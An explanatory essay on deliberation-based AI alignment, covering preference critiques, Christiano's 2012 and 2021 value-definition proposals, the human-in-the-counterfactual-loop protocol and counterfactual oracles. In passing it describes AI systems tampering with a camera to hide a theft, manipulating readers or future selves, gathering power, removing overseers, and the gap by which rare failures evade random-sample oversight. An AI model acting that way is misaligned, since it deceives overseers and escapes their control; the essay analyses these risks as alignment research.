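# Deliberation as a way to find what humans actually prefer, and which kind Paul Christiano's iterated amplification relies on

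## Why deliberation is proposed as a route to people's actual preferences

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Most of its working methods are designed to satisfy the preferences people express. Proposals based on deliberation would instead have an AI system act on what people would conclude after careful thought, alone or with others, and give less weight to what they say or choose today. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described several ways of doing this, including a training scheme he calls iterated amplification. Writers on the subject tend to call deliberation "reflection".

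### Words, choices and second thoughts

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant that she wants to be asleep by eleven every night, but on most nights that week she stays up to watch another television episode. When she thinks it over on Sunday, she regrets all but two of those nights, when she was on the phone with her sister, who was watching the same series. She wouldn't give up those two for more sleep. Her judgement after reflection differs from both what she said and what she did. An assistant that followed her words would have switched the television off every night, while one that learned from her choices would have lined up more episodes.

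Psychologists and economists have documented many such gaps, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a good number of them. People plan to wait for a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it is about to become available. They favour a medical treatment when a doctor gives its survival rate and turn against it when the doctor gives the equivalent mortality rate. Their stated preferences change depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often value the chosen option more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran use this evidence to support their own thesis, but framing effects and present bias are among the better-known findings in the behavioural sciences.

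AI researchers know that people make mistakes, and the usual way of allowing for them is a formula known as Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where *P(c)* is the probability that a person makes choice *c*, *E[U(c)]* is the value she can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows she almost always takes the best option. A system that observes enough choices can work backwards to an estimate of *U*.

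The formula treats lapses as random noise, but the woman's lapses come at the same hour and for the same reason each night, so a system using it would conclude that she values late television. A more basic problem is that reversing the sign of both β and *U* leaves every probability unchanged, so a record of choices is equally consistent with a person who reliably pursues what she values and one who reliably pursues the opposite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a bias towards simpler models does not rule out interpretations like the second. Identifying which choices were mistakes therefore requires something besides the choices themselves, and the person's own considered judgement is an obvious candidate.

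### Two kinds of preference

A person's *actual preferences* are what she would want an AI to satisfy, judged by her own standards. Her *preferences-on-reflection* are what she would prefer after some process of careful thought. The Sunday judgement is a modest instance of a preference-on-reflection. It can also reveal an actual preference only if there was one to reveal, which is disputed. In a 2019 analysis of deliberation as a way to find actual preferences, Issa Rice declined to define the term. Rice's reason was that nobody understands meta-ethics (the study of what evaluative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true) well enough to say what "actual preferences" should refer to, or whether they exist.

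The dispute matters because it changes what deliberation has to do. If people's actual preferences exist before they reflect, deliberation is a way to discover them, and one can ask how accurate it is. Many philosophers hold instead that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value under idealised reflection. On that view, there is no independent answer for the reflection to get right. The two views agree in easy cases, such as Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he believes it is gin, when it is petrol. On both, he is making a mistake that better information would correct. The views differ when a week of thought and a year of thought would lead the same woman to different conclusions about how to live. Someone who thinks reflection discovers an existing answer can at least ask which conclusion is closer to the truth. Someone who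 thinks reflection determines the answer must first say which reflection counts, and it is not obvious what could justify the choice.

### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) is arguably the strongest recent case for giving up preferences as the target altogether. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who call the approach they oppose "preferentist", start from how little information a preference contains. Formally, it orders two options without recording why one ranks above the other. "Another episode over sleep" doesn't mention the sister, so an assistant that had only the ordering would keep offering episodes after she had lost interest in the series. On their account, people construct preferences when they need them, by evaluating the options under several values, weighing those values against each other where they can, and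 then deciding.

People sometimes cannot rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. No single utility scale can represent this, so a system that maximises one has to assume a ranking that the person does not have.

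Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI could respond to changing preferences by aiming at *informed* preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more. They allow that this could extend to what she would want if she deliberated more about her values, but they regard it as only a partial solution. It works when preferences change because someone has learned something, but not when they change through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience, or adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. If the AI instead serves whatever she wants at the moment, it has an opening to manipulate her wants. Averaging over her past, present and future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to set. The paper concludes that preferences can hardly serve as a coherent target and proposes the ideal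 of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants, leaves hard choices to her, respects her values above her passing requests, and refuses to harm others. Society as a whole would have to negotiate what the ideal contains.

The critique is still current two years later. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the preferentist approach as the field's dominant technical paradigm. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training on people's judgements, cannot distinguish a deep moral commitment from a surface preference.

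Much of the reply to these critics can be found in their own papers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to extend a person's preferences to new situations in ways that she would endorse. On their account, a good assistant lets a user's values grow through acceptable forms of reflection and protects them from manipulation, so it must be able to tell the two apart. Both requirements reintroduce a standard of "better by my lights" that is distinct from what the person says or picks. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also rejects aggregated human preferences as a target, then defends its own minimum standard as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. Kanwal and Tran, who see preferences as always under construction, still ask that the changes be "reflectively endorsed".

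The critique therefore succeeds against the idea that people have a finished list of preferences in their heads. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that a person's considered judgement should have authority over her impulses. Deliberation still faces a problem, because a long enough course of thinking might be one of the transforming experiences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. In that case, the person would end up with different values without having discovered anything about what she wanted at the start.

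### Three routes

Rice lists three ways in which one might get at actual preferences, without claiming that the list is complete.

1. *Solve meta-ethics.* Researchers would establish whether there are facts about what people should value, use the answer to fix what "actual preferences" means, and then go and find them.
2. *Solve meta-philosophy.* Researchers would work out what philosophy is, or what human brains are doing when they make philosophical progress. They would then use that understanding to solve meta-ethics and proceed as before.
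3. *Deliberate for a long time.* A person or a group would think for a long time under idealised conditions, or an AI system would somehow approximate what they would have concluded.

Long deliberation is attractive because nobody has to settle the philosophy in advance. The people who deliberate may decide that solving meta-ethics is the best way forward, in which case this route leads into one of the others, or they may find that they can do without it. But someone still has to specify who does the thinking, for how long, with what help, and how to read off the result. Some philosophical theories appeal to what an ideal observer, or humanity as a whole, would endorse on reflection, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly object that it is far from clear how to put such principles into practice. Christiano's proposals are best understood as attempts to do so.

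### Imitation, reward and the overseer

The practical obstacle is that the woman's assistant has to act at eleven on Monday night, before she has formed her Sunday judgement. The assistant must either predict that judgement or have learned enough of it in training to act as if it had predicted it. Two main training methods are relevant here.

*Imitation* means adjusting a model until its output resembles examples of what a person wrote or did. Language models acquire most of their grasp of human concepts this way, from very large amounts of human text. An imitating assistant would learn from the woman's past Sunday reflections and produce the sort of thing she would say in the next one.

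In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries something and receives a score, the *reward*, instead of copying an example. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A person can give the score, but people are slow, so engineers usually train a second model to do it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, typically through a version of the Boltzmann formula above. The main model is then trained using the reward model's scores. An assistant trained this way would try different ways of handling the evening and learn which ones the woman would rate highly on Sunday.

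Imitation and reward training tend to fail in different ways. A model trained to imitate a person stays close to what she would have produced, including her errors, and imitation alone gives it little means of surpassing her. A model trained on reward can find good answers that would never have occurred to her, but it can also find answers that score well only because the reward model is flawed, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. The choice of method therefore affects how much anyone can trust the result to show what a person would have concluded.

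Both methods need an *overseer*, the person or group whose judgement trains or guides an AI system, to supply the examples or the scores. The overseer need not be the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the workers who compare outputs for today's language models usually judge whether an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they would want as users. In iterated amplification, the overseer answers hard questions with help from copies of the model being trained. The scheme has a version for each method.

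### What it means for deliberation to converge

Hopes for long deliberation often rest on the claim that it converges, and people use the word for at least three different things.

*Stability* means that further thought no longer changes the conclusion. A doctor spends a year deciding whether to leave medicine, chooses to stay, and doesn't change her mind after another year of thought. *Agreement* means that different starting points lead to the same conclusion. A brother and sister who disagree about whether to sell their late mother's house talk it through over a summer and both come to favour keeping it. *Correctness* means that the conclusion is a good one, as when two physicians argue over a diagnosis and settle on the disease the patient really has.

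None of these guarantees the next. The brother and sister might each have reached a lasting view, his for selling and hers for keeping, which would be stability without agreement. The physicians might have agreed on the wrong disease. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how good the long-run future might be, separates these claims in the phrase "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". "Widespread" means that most people with power agree, and "accurate" means that their view is correct. "Motivational" also requires that people who have understood what is good are moved to pursue it.

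Correctness is the hardest of the three to test for values. A biopsy can show that the physicians were wrong, but no comparable test exists for a conclusion about how to live. If there are facts about value, people could reach a stable and unanimous conclusion through deliberation and still be wrong about them. If a conclusion is right because idealised reflection leads to it, the only errors to look for are in the procedure, and trusting the outcome is only as justified as deliberating in that way.

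Rice compared the candidate deliberative procedures and remained unsure which one Christiano's iterated amplification relies on. It is also unclear whether human deliberation, under any of these procedures, can do what the proposal requires of it.

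## Defining the goal by what a person would conclude: Christiano's proposals of 2012 and 2021

The idea that an AI should act on the outcome of reflection predates Christiano's work. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*. Under this proposal, an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and should act where those extrapolated wishes agree. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, illustrates the extrapolation with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you imagine she would want it if she knew what you know. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do the same for all of humanity, across far larger gaps in knowledge. He described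 the goal but left open how a machine would compute it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this family of ideas *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano specified exactly which agent and which conditions to use.

### A person, a computer and a number

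Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely. He claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously end in disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), a short companion post on LessWrong, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition at least lets people make precise objections. He did not wait for the philosophy because, he argued, people should work on avoiding catastrophe while it threatens and delegate whatever philosophical work they can to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

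That someone is hypothetical, and the first step is to say who she is. Researchers record a particular person's brain in detail. Many programs could have produced those recordings, and the definition refers to the simplest of them. Writing *D* for the recordings and |*p*| for the length of a program *p*, one can put the idea roughly as

$$H = \arg\min_{p}\,\{\,|p| : p \text{ reproduces } D\,\}$$

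*H* is a mathematical stand-in for the person. It maps what she sees and hears to what she does, including in situations she has never met. Nobody has to find *H*, because it is enough for the definition that a search through every possible program, shortest first, would eventually reach it. Christiano later responded to the worry that minds are too fragile to capture this way. He argued that a slightly wrong model would predict the person badly, so observations of her would quickly rule it out. This reply works best for situations like those in the recordings. A simple program might match her behavior in all of them but differ from it in other situations, and the second step puts her in a very unusual one.

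In that step, *H* sits at a terminal, *T*, connected to a computer with unlimited speed and memory. She types in a program and gets back its output, however long the calculation. One commenter feared that such a powerful machine would have to be a friendly mind, or else it might alter *H*'s brain to make its explanations easier. The reply was that *T* is only an idealised ordinary computer, such as a version of Python with unlimited memory, and contains no mind until *H* builds one.

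Christiano expected her to begin by making herself a very pleasant place to work. For company, she might then create copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth. Together they could take as long as they wanted to decide what should be done. A program that never finishes could leave her waiting forever, so the definition could limit each calculation to a period such as a million years. But she will eventually want to run calculations longer than any fixed limit, and Christiano saw no complete safeguard against programs that never finish.

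At the end, *H* and whatever community she has created return a single number between 0 and 1, called *U*, and the AI's goal is to make *U* as high as possible. Once *H* and *T* are fixed, *U* is fixed too, like the millionth digit of π, and no action can change it. The AI's behavior matters to *U* only because the people inside the calculation can study the AI. Suppose they simulate a world like ours with the AI in it, and return 0.9 if it protects the people there and 0.1 if it harms them. An AI that understands this will expect a high number if it behaves well, so it will behave well. Christiano hoped that they could steer it in detail this way, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent, and that they could watch it reasoning about them as they decided on the reward. One commenter compared the arrangement to a trade, in which the AI cares only about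 a number in an imaginary world, the inhabitants of that world care about the real one, and each side can give the other what it wants.

### The objections of 2012

Christiano claimed that the AI could hold well-founded beliefs about *U* without calculating it, as people can. For example, someone who reflected for a thousand years would almost certainly not want an AI to torture anybody, so an AI able to follow that reasoning would avoid torture even if it knew nothing else about that person's conclusions.

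The cryptographer Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, doubted at the time that an AI could reason about such an abstract definition. In the sharpest version of this doubt in the comments, a cryptographic hash replaces the brain recordings. The hash is a short string of characters that a computer derives from the recordings and that nobody can feasibly work back from. The definition of *H* now begins with a search for the recordings that match the string. It still picks out the same person, and torture is still as bad according to *U*. But an AI that has only the string cannot learn anything about her from it, so it may not be able to draw every conclusion about *U* that people can.

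Christiano's write-up offered a fallback for an AI that could not do such reasoning itself, which was to borrow the models that people have of one another, or simply ask. The critic objected that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that nobody could say what it should ask, since nobody can define "torture" formally. The point about asking is weaker now, because today's language models learn a working grasp of such words from text. But the objection still has force because the AI must infer that a program defined by a search over brain recordings will behave like the people it knows about, and little in its ordinary experience tests that inference.

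An AI that could not tell what *U* favours might also start by gathering computing power to find out, and one commenter warned that it could use up the universe doing so. Another thought that an AI smart enough to see the value of taking control would also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This commenter worried more that, with realistic computing power, the AI would never manage to do anything. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* adds that people can hardly test or debug a design whose philosophical reasoning they do not understand. It also argues that such a design seems to need superhuman powers before it can solve its philosophical problems, so the most dangerous period comes first.

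Another worry was that the AI could influence the hypothetical person. If she reasons about what the AI will do, it might choose its behaviour so that she settles on a goal that is easy to satisfy. The commenter who raised this worry considered it for a while a strong objection to indirect normativity in general, but accepted the reply that the AI has no influence over people who pay no attention to it. They can do their thinking without simulating it, just as they should avoid running any other dangerous AI in the hypothetical world. Christiano, however, noted that they would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because this is how they control it. The protection therefore lasts only until they decide they are ready, and the proposal relies on them to judge that correctly.

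The least satisfactory reply was to the question of whether an ordinary person could do the task. One commenter wrote, "A village fool would fail," and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would not. The reply addressed how clever the AI has to be, not the person. Another commenter imagined being kidnapped and locked in a box for life with a moral question, becoming mentally ill after ten years and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that the person in his proposal has unlimited computing power and would not be alone or uncomfortable for long. Others objected that she would then have to found a productive society from nothing and keep its values, and her own, from drifting. They added that small early choices might determine the outcome, and that she might create an attractive companion to pass the time and never return to the question.

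Christiano also pointed out that the person would soon notice that she was in a hypothetical situation, which might change her view of how much hypothetical people matter. Someone else suggested that if people's real values are largely selfish, the people inside the hypothetical would direct the AI to benefit themselves instead of the living humans who built it. These worries seem more damaging than the ones about the AI, because a more capable AI would not remove them. It would only predict more accurately what an isolated person with unlimited power ends up wanting, and nobody has experience with such people.

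A reply post, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, argues that Christiano had formalised only a safe way of outsourcing value extrapolation to simulated humans, not value extrapolation itself. It proposes instead to identify the human decision procedure through neuroscience, idealise it by its own standards and give the result to an AI. The post describes Christiano's proposal fairly, but he had intended the outsourcing. Idealising a decision procedure by its own standards still requires working out what those standards imply, which is much of the philosophical work that Christiano hoped to postpone.

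### Deferring to a slightly later self

The hypothetical person of 2012 has to judge everything, at the end of a process that may have changed her beyond recognition. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page from his blog on AI control, Christiano considers a smaller task. The usual definition would be

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge the world } w \text{ to be, after idealised reflection}$$

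and he replaces the world *w* with an action *a*:

$$U'(a) = \text{how good I would judge the action } a \text{ to be, after idealised reflection}$$

Possible worlds are vast, and someone might have to become a very different person to evaluate one, whereas "actions are close to home". The reflection behind *U′* also only needs to be as wise as the AI it guides, because consequences the AI cannot foresee cannot affect its choice. Christiano thought a process fit to decide the entire future would have to meet a much higher standard.

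The 2021 proposal tries to reach that higher standard through a series of small judgements. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about another problem, which it introduces with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI searches for plans after which a camera will show the diamond in place, and some of those plans involve tampering with the camera. Since the AI can predict what the camera will show, it must in some sense know about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report what it knows. If a narrow form of this problem were solved, the AI would honestly answer unambiguous questions that people can understand. It still could not say how good the consequences of an action are, or whether an alien form of life matters morally, but an appendix describes how its narrow answers might be enough anyway.

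A person can use them to judge whether she would trust a slightly later version of herself. The AI considers many possible worlds, and most of them contain someone she could delegate to. She picks her favourite, *H*₁. The AI predicts whom *H*₁ would pick, then whom that person would pick, and so on for a long time. In a world without chance, this amounts to

$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{h}\, V_{H_t}(h), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\, V_{H_{\text{limit}}}(a)$$

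where $V_{H_t}(h)$ is how much $H_t$ would like to delegate to person *h*, and the AI takes the action *a*\* that the final delegate likes best. With chance included, each step selects a probability distribution over delegates, and Christiano and colleagues leave open how to combine their views.

Their steps are about a day long, but this example uses yearly steps because they are easier to follow. Suppose that in October 2026 a fish-farming company offers a landowner either a hundred-year lease on her marsh at a high rent or a one-year lease at a low rent. She has never considered whether fish suffer, or how much it matters if they do. Her AI must reply to the offer this week.

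- **2026 to 2027.** The AI predicts many versions of her a year from now. She asks whether each is healthy and solvent, and whether anyone has threatened or impersonated her. She rejects one who fell ill because of a faulty boiler and chooses one who is well and has begun to read about fish. She does not have to decide anything about fish herself.
- **2027 to 2028.** This later self does not exist yet, so the AI predicts her answers. She prefers a successor who has talked to both fish farmers and biologists to one who has heard only the farmers.
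- **2028 to 2029.** By now she has strong opinions and distrusts them a little. She chooses a successor who has spent the year with people who disagree with her.
- **2029 to 2030.** She delegates to a friend, a biologist, whose judgement on this subject she considers better than her own. The scheme permits this.

The biologist of 2030 may conclude that the farm should close, that it is harmless, or that she needs another ten years. The AI need not know which. Under the short lease she could act on any of these conclusions, and under the long one she could not, so the AI signs the short lease. It does all the predicting in 2026, before anyone has lived through those years. (In a related scheme, the human in the counterfactual loop, the AI occasionally consults a real person.)

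Christiano and colleagues answer the objection that no AI could predict what distant people will think by arguing that the AI does not need to predict this in any detail. It needs to keep people safe, acquire influence that they can use flexibly, and wait for them to work out what they want. Christiano and colleagues also argue that an AI seeking power for itself would need to make similar predictions, because it would have to reason about gathering resources for later copies of itself.

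"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the 2021 report, states what its proposal assumes. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be compatible with competing for resources. People must accept a future in which AI systems mostly do the basics while humanity decides what it wants. The AI and the people in the chain must also be capable of reasoning that is roughly as complicated as the report's.

Errors can also accumulate. If four yearly choices each had an independent 95% chance of being sound, all four would be sound about 81% of the time. Daily choices over the same four years, at 99.9% each, would all be sound only about 23% of the time. These figures are invented and ignore that a later self can sometimes correct an earlier one's mistake, but they show how reliable each step has to be. Christiano and colleagues compare the process to a bucket brigade and regard the risk as essentially inevitable,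 because people who live ordinary lives already choose each day what sort of person will choose tomorrow. They write that it is "not at all clear" whether the chain leads somewhere good, but this seems to them basically the same question as without AI.

### Influences that nobody notices

People can be manipulated in daily life, and powerful AI systems make this hazard worse. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is more paperclips. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her life to making them. She passed every daily check along the way because she was fed, safe and in her right mind. An AI that relied on her final opinion would conclude that the advertisement had done her good.

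Their remedy is to average over the futures she would have considered equally good before she watched any advertisement. Suppose she might see any of a thousand advertisements and has no strong preference among them. If 999 of her possible future selves find a life of paperclips absurd and one finds it admirable, the AI should side with the 999. Nobody has to detect the manipulation, because manipulation works by steering someone to an outcome that is rare among those futures, and averaging cancels it.

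The same averaging can go wrong when good thinking is the rare outcome. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an atmosphere whose composition slowly drives people mad without their noticing any symptoms. If most possible atmospheres do this, most of a person's possible futures end in madness, and the average favours the mad conclusion. They would let the AI override the average when one situation is closest to the conditions humans have historically lived in. This seems sensible for air, but it helps less with a new technology or a new kind of society, where nobody knows which features of the old conditions kept people's thinking sound. The method also requires the AI to work out what would have happened if other agents, including hostile ones, had acted differently, and Christiano and colleagues do not know whether it could.

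Making its owner rich in a competitive economy is hard for an AI, and persuading her future self to be delighted with very little might be easier. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. If the landowner's delegate in one future judges the others by questioning the AI about them, the AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants of those futures easy to please.

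### Christiano's reasons for the change, and what still fails

In the discussion of the 2021 report, Wei Dai asked Christiano what was wrong with the 2012 version. Christiano first gave the old doubt that an AI might be able to acquire power and still be unable to reason about a program that would take an enormously long time to run. He gave less weight to a second reason, that people in circumstances so unlike ours might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The new definition involves only people who live in the real world under their AI's protection, although they may hand questions to a simulation if they wish. Ideally, he wrote, none of them could ever infer from their surroundings that they were among the people responsible for working out the AI's goal, which would remove the difficulty he had raised in 2012. He also wanted the goal to depend only on the kinds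 of questions that a realistic method could train an AI to answer honestly, which excludes facts about immensely long calculations.

Dai doubted that the new questions were as easy as Christiano hoped. Each delegate picks a favourite successor rather than the most likely one, so after many steps the chain may end in a very improbable world. An AI that seeks power only needs to predict probable futures well. Christiano replied that he meant delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist, partly because very alien humans would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. This restriction helps, but it works against the purpose of the chain, which is to reach people who understand things nobody understands now.

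Dai also asked how the AI would get the final delegate's opinion about a decision in 2026 if she is occupied with her own life. A copy of her, placed in a virtual room and told the situation, would know that her world was not real, which the new version was meant to avoid. Christiano proposed asking each person only what she wants for her own future. If the AI predicts that it could not give her that because it had failed to gather resources years earlier, it goes back and considers a different course. She never has to judge whether her world should have come about, and she does not know that the AI might abandon it.

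Christiano conceded that the strong form of this probably fails. Suppose that in one future the AI signed the hundred-year lease, and the landowner met her husband at the fish farm. By 2030 she can see that the lease was a mistake. But if she says so, the AI will choose another course and the marriage will never happen, so she may well report that she is satisfied. If enough people look for signs that a future is their own and favour it, the AI can no longer use their complaints to identify bad early decisions, and it loses its reason to gather resources for them. Christiano did not see how to restore that incentive without giving up the separation between judge and inhabitant that protects people from manipulation.

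He distinguished this loyalty to one's own world from the case in which people come to regret something about their early deliberation, such as a year spent listening only to fish farmers. He thought such regret is a problem for any approach. Loyalty to one's own world is more specific to this approach, though he expected it to be even worse in many rival definitions of human values, including those in which overseers compare their own world with alternatives. Proposals that avoid indirect normativity seemed to him to escape such problems only by being very vague about what "values" means.

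## The human in the counterfactual loop

The definitions of 2012 and 2021 depend on predictions about people whom nobody can ever question. In an earlier, simpler proposal by Christiano, the predictions are about a real person who occasionally answers. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, another page from his blog on AI control, he describes three familiar ways of supervising a machine that trades assets, operates heavy equipment or fights a war. The machine can run on its own, follow a human's instructions, or run while a human watches and overrides it when necessary. He adds a fourth, in which the machine very rarely consults a human and always does what it predicts she would have told it to do if consulted. The human is "in the counterfactual loop" because the machine mostly follows instructions that she would have given but never did.

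### Ten questions a day

Suppose a pension fund uses Christiano's protocol to run a trading system that makes a million decisions a day. One of them is whether to buy a mining company's shares, which will probably rise in price.

1. The system flips a biased coin that lands heads with a very small probability. His figure is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
2. On heads, the system sends the question to a human overseer, along with the context she needs. She can take hours or days to answer.
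3. On tails, it asks nobody.
4. In both cases, it predicts what she would eventually say if the coin had landed heads, and it acts on that prediction immediately.
5. When a real answer arrives, the system uses it as a training example to improve later predictions.

If the overseer would have found out that the mine is poisoning a river and refused the purchase, a good predictor anticipates the refusal and the system doesn't buy, even without a rule about rivers. Christiano thinks this matters because any simple rule for buying assets will sometimes fail, for legal, political or ethical reasons that its designers did not foresee.

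With a million decisions a day and a one-in-100,000 chance of consultation on each, the fund would need about ten consultations a day. If each takes four hours, five people working eight-hour days can handle them all. Spending just one minute on every decision would take more than two thousand people. The fund could also give each of the ten questions to a panel of twelve for a full day, since no decision is delayed while the panel deliberates. Christiano notes that this lets any group act as the overseer, and he mentions a "democracy-in-the-loop" as the extreme case. The protocol is a deliberative procedure because the system acts within a second on a judgement that would have taken people a day to reach.

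But if the panel takes a week to answer, a change in its views reaches the predictor a week late.

### Why anyone still asks a person

A sufficiently good predictor might not need a real overseer. Christiano imagines telling it to predict what Bob would say if someone had trained him for the job. But to be cautious, he assumes that the consultations have to take place, because they give the predictor a concrete event to predict. Asking what the overseer will answer if the coin lands heads calls for an ordinary conditional prediction, and sometimes the coin does land heads and she answers.

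Consulting the human also supplies training data. A weak system may need a lot of it, although many similar machines can share what they collect. A more sophisticated system needs less because it can infer more from what people say. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect the speaker to object to any plan that involves dropping them, without having seen a box dropped. The last reason to consult the human is to keep her in practice, since an overseer who steps in once a century may forget what she is supposed to do. Christiano considers the need for practice a very weak requirement, because one person can oversee thousands of machines and still review only a few decisions a day.

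Engineers usually collect and label training examples before they put a system to use, and the system may then meet cases unlike those examples. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that under his protocol any decision can become a training example, and is chosen only after the system has made it. If the system cannot predict the coin flip that determines whether a human checks a decision, it cannot save its good behaviour for the decisions someone will check. The checked decisions are a random sample of all its decisions, so good behaviour on them is evidence of good behaviour on the rest.

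Christiano calls this a formal guarantee, but it is much stronger for common mistakes than for rare ones. If the trading system gets one decision in a hundred wrong, about three of the 300 decisions the overseer sees each month will be wrong, and she will start to notice. The system makes about a million decisions a day, so if one in a million is a ruinous mistake, it makes one every day, but she will see one by coin flip only about once in 270 years.

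### Whose mistake it was

The protocol requires a predictor of considered judgement, a coin flip the system cannot predict, overseers competent to answer the question, and a system with no incentive to get rid of the overseers.

Christiano argues that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, so good enough predictors will certainly exist by the time AI is broadly as capable as people. This argument seems hasty when the deliberation is long. An overseer who spends a week on the mining company will read documents and call people, and her conclusion will depend on what she finds. A human can do each part of that work, but no human can do all of it in a second. To predict her conclusion that quickly, the system must either already know what she would find or guess it from what such companies are usually like.

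Christiano does not claim to have solved the problem of a system's motives. A flexible system that wanted to remove its overseer would have many opportunities under any kind of supervision. The counterfactual loop adds the predictor to the existing weak points, which include the communication channel and the human's understanding of the situation, but he considers this a minor addition. The loop also takes little of the human's time, so she can examine the system's plans in more detail, including plans that might exclude her.

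With a strong predictor, every failure of the system is either a prediction error or an error that the overseer would also have made. If the fund buys the mining shares because the system missed the river pollution, and the overseer would have found it, that is a prediction error. If the company hid the pollution so well that a day's research would have turned up nothing, the overseer would have bought the shares too. Better prediction reduces only the first kind of error. When the predictor is weak, the system will make mistakes that the overseer would have caught, but Christiano argues that its failures won't come from having different preferences from hers.

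Christiano also proposes a test. Researchers would record the circumstances of a decision, let people deliberate about it at length, and see whether the AI or a human is better at predicting what they conclude. Even a weak predictor might do better than a human who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. If the AI does better, the objection to letting it decide becomes "substantially weaker". He applies this even to autonomous weapons. He thinks a counterfactual loop that passed the test would answer the most common human-rights concerns about them, though he worries more that such weapons make killing easy.

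### Counterfactual oracles

A similar device comes from work on *oracles*, AI systems that do nothing except answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. If everyone believes its forecast that a share price will collapse, they sell and the price collapses. Worse, a capable oracle might choose answers that manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to reward the oracle only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. They call such an occasion an *erasure*. An automatic system hides the answer, waits to see what happens, and scores the prediction. On all other occasions the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone looks at what it wrote. With a quadratic score, the reward is

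$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The answer that maximises the expected reward is

$$o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$$

which is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers gains the oracle nothing, because it has no readers on the occasions that count. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by drawing the actual and the counterfactual world as two linked diagrams. The reward depends only on the counterfactual one, so the incentive to influence the actual one disappears.

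Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted profit, so the prediction partly fulfilled itself. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. For the same company, a public prediction of 10.5 would have come exactly true, so an oracle that learned from public outcomes could drift toward that figure. The network learned only from erasures. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody read the prediction.

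The human in the counterfactual loop is a special case of the counterfactual oracle, a connection Wei Dai makes in a 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Heads corresponds to the erasure, and *F* is what the overseer says. Dai adds that the oracle's answer must not influence the person who supplies the correct one. This is hard to ensure for the pension fund, because the system has already bought or declined the shares while the overseer is still thinking. If she finds out which it did, she may be inclined to agree, and the predictor will then learn from answers it influenced.

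Issa Rice's comparison of deliberative procedures includes a more personal use of the oracle, which is to learn today what one would say in a week. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to leave medicine. She asks the oracle how strongly, from 0 to 10, she will favour leaving after a week of careful thought. In the rare case of an erasure, she sees no answer, spends the week thinking and records her number, and the automatic system uses it to score the oracle. Otherwise she reads the prediction immediately and saves the week. She must really spend the week thinking after an erasure, because the quality of the predictions depends on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, since the first would then be predicting the answer of someone who had read the second's prediction.

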